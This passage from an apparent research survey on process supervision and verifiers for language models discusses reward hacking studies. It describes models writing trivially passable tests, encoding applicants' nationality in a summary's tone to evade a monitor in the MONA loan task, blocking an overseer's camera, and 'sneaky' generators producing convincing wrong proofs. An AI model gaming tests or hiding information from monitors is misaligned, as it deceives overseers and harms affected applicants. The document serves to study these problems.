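The team gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. If a comment has probability $P$ of being right, its expected value is

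$$P \cdot S - V - (1-P) \cdot F,$$

where $S$ is the saving from a correct comment, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the extra cost of a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would cost an hour is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. For a fault that would cost six minutes, the chance has to be about 94%. (The times are invented.)

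OpenAI uses a different verifier for training, where it accepts more false alarms to catch more errors. The Qwen team is more concerned about false alarms in training, because false alarms penalise correct code.

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for code written by people. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and they don't count missed bugs. A code change also doesn't prove that the comment was right. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. This may be partly because the reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model and share blind spots.

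### ToolComp and step labels for agents

An agent that uses tools works in fairly clear steps, each with a thought, a tool call and the tool's output. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) collected 485 questions that need several dependent tool calls, such as a search followed by a calculation. People marked each step of an agent's attempt as correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones. The agent then continued from the corrected step. This produced 1,731 step labels, as well as the kind of human corrections that researchers gave up on collecting in the founding studies in mathematics.

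The team showed 16 models a faulty step and its human rewrite, and asked which was better. The models averaged 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best scored 80.2%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

To compare process and outcome supervision, the team trained reward models on labels and corrections from GPT-4o rather than from people. The two versions of GPT-4o in the previous test had scored only 71% and 73%. Each reward model then chose one of 30 attempts at every question. When the attempts came from a small Llama model, the process model chose a correct answer 42.7% of the time and the outcome model 23.9%. After the Llama model was fine-tuned, the process model reached 60.3%, about 11 points above the outcome model.

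This lead depended on the rule for combining step scores:

| Score for the whole attempt | Right answers |
|---|---|
| highest step score | 60.3% |
| average | 25.7% |
| lowest step score | 23.7% |
| product | 23.1% |

With any rule except taking the highest step score, the process model would have lost to the outcome model by more than 20 points. The highest score usually comes from a late step, and an agent can recover from an early mistake, so this rule seems to measure mainly whether the attempt ended well, as soft rollout labels do in mathematics. The team compared the rules on the same benchmark it used to compare the reward models, which may also have inflated the process model's lead.

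The process model scored 55.4% without access to each tool's output, down from 60.3% with it. The drop gives a rough idea of how much worse a verifier does when it judges an action before the agent takes it, as it has to when the action is irreversible.

Another step verifier for agents, AgentPRM (Choudhury, 2025), gets its labels by estimating step values from sampled continuations, as in mathematics. *Before the Rollout Ends* warns that verifiers trained to score partial attempts can become unreliable when the agent or the software around it changes. Tests can also supply the labels if a task has planned stages. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, runs separate tests after each stage on a copy of the agent's files, and most of these tests also recheck earlier work. But each stage is as large as a new software release, so a failed test does little to identify which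 action caused the problem.

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critic models to comment on a coding agent's work every 5 or 10 actions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the first training examples and later ranked the critics' own comments. A critic may point out an error, such as repeating a failed command, and suggest a direction. Its instructions forbid it to supply code or commands, which limits how much of the solution it can give the agent.

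With the critic's advice, all six agents in the test solved more of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, by 5.6 to 16.0 points. For one agent, the cost per problem also fell from 7 cents to 3, because it finished in fewer steps. The individual comments were less reliable than one would expect from these gains. In a sample taken after the first stage of training, a judge model rated only 29% of the critic's advice as both correct and specific, compared with 67% for Opus. It rated another 18% of the critic's advice as misleading.

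### Rubrics for writing, advice and research

Essays and advice can't be checked by running tests, so developers often give the verifier a rubric, which is a list of criteria to score separately. If a model advises the pen shop on whether to change supplier, the criteria might be that the advice gives the correct share of faulty pens (15 of 96, or about 16%), compares other suppliers' prices, and mentions that one delivery is weak evidence. The separate scores show the reviser which criterion the advice failed.

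However, a criterion usually describes the whole text rather than a step in its reasoning, so the advice could meet all three criteria and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow. A generator can also satisfy some criteria superficially, for instance by naming another supplier's price and never using it.

The Qwen team uses rubrics to judge web pages on function, layout and appearance. When judges only read the source code, generators could earn higher scores by writing longer output. This was less effective against a judge that opened the page in a browser and used it. A verifier can also check parts of a research report against something outside the text. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes checking whether the report matches what the agent did from checking whether evidence supports its claims. A rubric for originality or importance has no comparable external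 check.

Evidence from related tasks suggests that a model judge's agreement with people varies by criterion. The Qwen team compared one such judge with human annotations of coding tasks. When given a reference solution, the judge had an F1 of 91 for whether the instructions were clear but 81 for whether the tests matched the instructions, which requires working out what the tests cover.

CriticGPT offers some evidence from general assistant tasks. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT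 had flagged. A critique may also mislead a reviewer.

Neither test measures whether a verifier agrees with experts about the steps of an argument. A developer who wants to measure this should have two experts mark the same steps independently, then compare the verifier's marks with each expert's, counting missed errors separately from false alarms.

### Whether a new task suits the method

Four questions help to decide whether to build a verifier-reviser system for a new task.

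1. Is there a checkable result? A complete check, like VAL's, can select training examples without human labels. With partial tests, someone also has to look for solutions that pass for the wrong reasons. If there is only a rubric, experts have to supply the standard.
2. Can the verifier locate errors? A developer can insert known errors into good work, as OpenAI's contractors did, and count how many the verifier finds. The test should also include errors that the generator makes by itself, since these may look quite different.
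3. Is revision cheaper than a fresh start? If a revision succeeds with probability $r$ at cost $c_r$, and a new attempt with probability $p$ at cost $c_n$, revision is the better use of compute when $r/c_r > p/c_n$. Both costs should include checking. Irreversible actions may rule out revision at any price.
4. Can experts audit a sample? They need to be able to judge the accepted work and some of the rejected work, within a time the developer can afford. If they can't, nobody will know whether the verifier's scores reflect real quality.

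The third question needs a direct comparison, because a larger system can do better for other reasons. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model call with a system that plans, checks and repairs its answers to 1,000 financial questions. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% right and the larger system almost none, because planning used up the budget. From 1,500 tokens upwards, the larger system led by 3 to 5 points. But at 1,500 tokens it wasn't allowed any repairs, so its lead there must have come from something other than repair, such as better planning of its searches.

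## Whether the safety case for process supervision carries over

People wanted process supervision for safety as well as accuracy. The safety argument depends on who judges each step and on what basis, so it may not carry over to a verifier, even one that agrees with people about most steps.

### The original argument

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought set out the safety case for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Developers can tune a whole system until its final results score well, or divide a task into parts that people understand, then supervise the reasoning in each. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

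Any measure of results is a proxy that can't fully separate what seems good from what is good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that as systems become more capable, they will find unwanted ways of raising it, such as compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. Lightman and colleagues cite this argument in favour of their method. They add that rewarding a process people endorse makes interpretable reasoning more likely.

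For the argument to work, four things have to hold:

- A person judges each step, or people delegate this to something whose behaviour they understand.
- The judgement rests on the step itself and not on the result it later leads to.
- The judge accepts only steps that people can follow.
- The written steps are the process that produced the answer.

Human labels met these conditions only in part. Under the PRM800K instructions, labellers were to mark a step as negative if its calculations were hard to verify, even if they were correct, which directly favours readable work. But the labellers also saw the known final answer, which may have influenced their labels. They labelled only training data, and the verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on these labels missed most solutions that reached a right answer through a wrong step. An automatic substitute should therefore be compared with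 this imperfect arrangement rather than with a person who reads every line.

### Rollout labels and a flawed answer key

A rollout label depends on whether completions from a step reach the accepted answer, regardless of the step's content. Nobody has endorsed the step itself, so rollout labels are a form of outcome supervision applied to individual steps.

Suppose the answer key for the pen problem wrongly gives 192 because its writer forgot about the faulty pens and multiplied 96 by 2. Here are two ways of continuing after 12 × 8 = 96, with invented counts.

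| Next step | Completions that match the key | Soft label | Is the step right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 − 15 = 81 | 0 of 8 | 0 | yes |
| "The shop sells the faulty pens at full price too" | 8 of 8 | 1 | no, it contradicts the problem |

A single wrong answer key among thousands only adds noise. But if the keys leave out faulty goods in every problem of this kind, a generator trained on these labels will learn to leave them out too, and the step scores will reward the exact sentence that does so. A person reading the second step would probably object, although a labeller who had seen the answer 192 might hesitate.

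More completions wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of the chance of matching the key more precise. Rewarding the change in the generator's own step value wouldn't help either, because it leaves the incentive to exploit the key unchanged.

The problem gets worse when the model can influence the check. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests can make them easy to pass. Rollouts would then give a high value to the step that wrote the easy tests, because more completions succeed after it.

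### MONA and rewards based on foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this case at Google DeepMind in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

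$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's forecast:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only those whose value the overseer can recognise in advance.

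The experiments compared the two kinds of training in three settings. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, on two-step tasks. In these tasks, both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage, and the program was scored on those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for instance by giving them all the same expected output. If the task is to recognise prime numbers and every test uses a prime, a program that always answers "yes" passes. This model earned more reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on thorough held-out tests.

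In the other language task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The team had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while a positive or negative cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had conveyed nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. For a Welsh teacher it praised "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the team changed only the nationality to English, it warned about an "extremely low margin". The MONA-trained model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

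The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block and then pushed both in for a double reward, but fully myopic agents did not. With noisier overseer forecasts, agents needed to plan further ahead to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon gave good performance without agents blocking the camera.

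In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with a rollout. A frozen model read the summary and made the decision, and the result became the reward for the summary. The trained model again hid nationality in the summary's tone, this time because the frozen model responded to it. Training each step separately therefore gives little protection if the step's reward still comes from a result. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out step labels based on rollouts, such as those used in Math-Shepherd and GLoRe.

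Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards seem open to the same objection. They measure how a step changes another model's chance of success, so they reward the generator for writing whatever helps that model succeed, whether or not a person would see why it works.

MONA ranks ways of producing the overseer's approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is for overseers to approve an action only if they can see how they would finish the task from there. Having them predict how useful the action will be to the agent is less restrictive and still quite safe. Running the rest of the task in a simulator with an AI model ranks near the bottom, although it can prevent exploits that depend on features the simulator leaves out. Simulation doesn't offer that protection in written mathematics, because a simulated solution is the same kind of text as a real one.

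MONA doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as a program that stores the expected output of each test, so developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts before it proved brilliant. For these reasons, the team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. The team's experiments show how the incentive works in short tasks, but not how much MONA would reduce performance in long ones such as research mathematics.

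### Labels from expert grades and rubrics

A verifier trained on expert judgement comes closer to the overseer that MONA needs. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier was trained on experts' grades of proofs and of written criticism, not on matching answers. A proof with a gap therefore scores lower even if its conclusion is true, provided the verifier detects the gap. Ought's argument allows this kind of delegation, as long as people understand the judge and how it learned to judge.

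However, training changes the generator's proofs, so the verifier has to judge proofs that differ from any the experts saw. The experts' endorsement applies to these only as far as the verifier generalises. In Moshkov and colleagues' trial, the verifiers unanimously accepted the invalid symmetry argument, which would have earned full reward in training.

Rubrics written by experts make more of the judgement visible, since anyone can read the criteria and object to them. But a criterion that gives points for stating a certain intermediate result works like a small answer key, so a generator can earn the points by asserting the result without support, unless another criterion or the grader's own judgement catches this. For QED-Nano, a language model wrote the rubrics, so experts had a less direct role in setting the criteria.

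The model can also learn to exploit a learned verifier. The remedies that kept training stable relied on outcomes, so they restore some of the incentive that process supervision was meant to remove. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that a largely process-based system with a little outcome-based tuning would probably be safe enough. How much outcome-based tuning is too much is still an open question. It probably depends on how easily the model can influence the outcome check, since a model may be able to edit a software test but can't change the answer to a printed arithmetic problem.

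### Presented solutions and scratch reasoning

When Lightman and colleagues collected their labels, the model did its working in the written solution. Reasoning models produce long scratch reasoning before they present a solution, and verifiers such as those in Aletheia and QED read only the solution. Marking that solution line by line is therefore only outcome supervision of the scratch reasoning, even though it is process supervision of the written argument.

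How a model found a proof matters little, because it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, but how it arrived at advice can matter. Suppose a model decides in its scratch reasoning to recommend a new supplier for a pen shop because the owner seems to want one, then presents only the figures that favour a change. Each step it presents may be true, so a verifier that checks the steps one at a time will accept the advice.

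Scoring the scratch reasoning as well may not solve this, because penalising it can make it less informative. The model may stop writing down what draws the penalty without changing what it does. Under OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The aim is to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring.

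This separation can fail in practice. OpenAI found that some graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during training. Redwood Research's external review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests during training and before deployment that measure how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

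A developer who follows the guidelines can train on grades for the steps the model presents and use the scratch reasoning only to monitor for problems. Process supervision in the original sense then no longer covers most of what a reasoning model writes.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A readable solution supports the safety argument only if its steps helped produce the answer. In the lucky pen solution they evidently did not, because the model wrote 162 for 71 × 2, which is 142. A verifier can flag that line, but it can't determine where 162 came from. If training penalises only the visible mismatch, the generator may learn to write a line without the mismatch and still get the answer in the same way.

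One way to test whether a model's answer depends on a written step is to change the step and let the model continue. If somebody replaces 81 with 71 in the correct solution and the model goes on to 142, its answer depended on that step. If it writes 162 without comment, it got the answer some other way. Rollouts already contain similar evidence when a completion recovers from an error without acknowledging it, but a label that records only success or failure doesn't capture this.

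Dependence on the written text isn't enough either. In the loan task, the model saw only the summary when it made its decision, so the decision had to depend on it. The summary looked like ordinary financial reasoning but still conveyed the applicant's nationality. The team could show this only by changing the nationality and seeing the decisions change, and that test requires someone to suspect what the hidden information is.

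The monitor's penalty apparently did not cause the model to hide nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed it through tone instead. They suspect that the original model's reluctance to mention nationality shaped what it learned. The reward for the later decision made the hidden signal worth learning. If the summary's only reward had been the approval of a judge who read it for its plain meaning, the model would have had no reason to develop the signal.

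### Training for solutions that people can check

Readability is the easiest of the four conditions to test directly. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did so in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school mathematics. They found that training a generator only for right answers could make its solutions harder to check. To counter this, they trained models in repeated rounds:

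1. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A "helpful" generator earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
3. A "sneaky" generator earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, which gave the next verifier harder examples to learn from.

The team then asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate on the helpful generator's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky one's. Training a generator to write for a weak verifier can therefore make correct work easier for people to check, but it can also make wrong work more convincing. It also produced somewhat fewer correct answers than training for right answers alone.

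Kirchner and colleagues deliberately used a weak verifier, because a small model can't fill in large gaps in a solution. Developers of verifier-reviser systems usually want the strongest verifier they can get, and a strong verifier may accept leaps that people can't follow. They could also require each solution to pass a weaker verifier, and measure how accurately people judge the results. That would improve readability without putting human judgement into the labels. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier learned from known answers which solutions were correct, so a solution that reached the right answer by luck still counted as correct.

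### The case for using the approximation anyway

Defenders of the approximation can reply that it improves safety mainly by helping the people who audit the work. A verifier that locates suspected errors lets them check more of it. Suppose experts want to audit 100 solutions of ten steps each. At about 16 minutes a step, the rate in Pandit and colleagues' study, reading everything would take 267 hours. If the verifier flags 60 steps, the experts could check those and a random sample of the steps it passed.

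| Steps checked | Time | Highest plausible error rate among passed steps, if the sample has no errors | Ten-step solutions with a missed error at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 flagged, 59 passed | 32 hours | 5% | 40% |
| 60 flagged, 299 passed | 96 hours | 1% | 10% |
| all 1,000 | 267 hours | – | – |

The limits are at 95% confidence, and the last column assumes that errors are independent. Much of the saving disappears if the auditors want strong assurance about whole solutions. If they checked only the flagged steps, they would need 16 hours and would learn nothing about missed errors.

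The source of the labels still matters for such an audit. A verifier trained on rollout labels tends to pass solutions that are right by luck, so it would direct the auditors away from the cases that concern them most.

Defenders can also argue that a verifier extends supervision to work that people can't label in full. Ought wanted AI to help with long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, where results come late or never. Rollouts don't help there because they have no accepted answer to reach, but a verifier trained on expert judgement can still be used.

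Stuhlmüller and Byun's example of a literature review shows how this might work. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a model could answer the same questions about every study: whether it was a randomised trial, whether its participants resembled that person, and whether its risk of bias was acceptable. Experts could label a few hundred of these answers, train a verifier on them, and run it on far more studies than they could read. Each new judgement would resemble the training data, so the verifier's task would be easier than grading a whole report. Someone would still have to supervise the choice of questions, because a review can omit the most important study even if every answer is correct.

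A third reply is that more developers might use step-level feedback because automatic labels make it cheaper. Lightman and colleagues point out that safer methods often perform worse, which discourages their use, but process supervision improved performance in their experiments. They call this a negative "alignment tax" and say that it may not extend beyond mathematics.

Competition for performance could also push developers the other way. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure to tune the parts of a process-based system for its overall results, until the parts no longer did what their designers had intended. The choice of labels shows how this could happen. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, rollout labels gave slightly better best-of-8 accuracy than human labels but produced the verifier that was worst at finding errors. A developer who compared the labels only by final answers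 would choose the ones with the weakest safety case.
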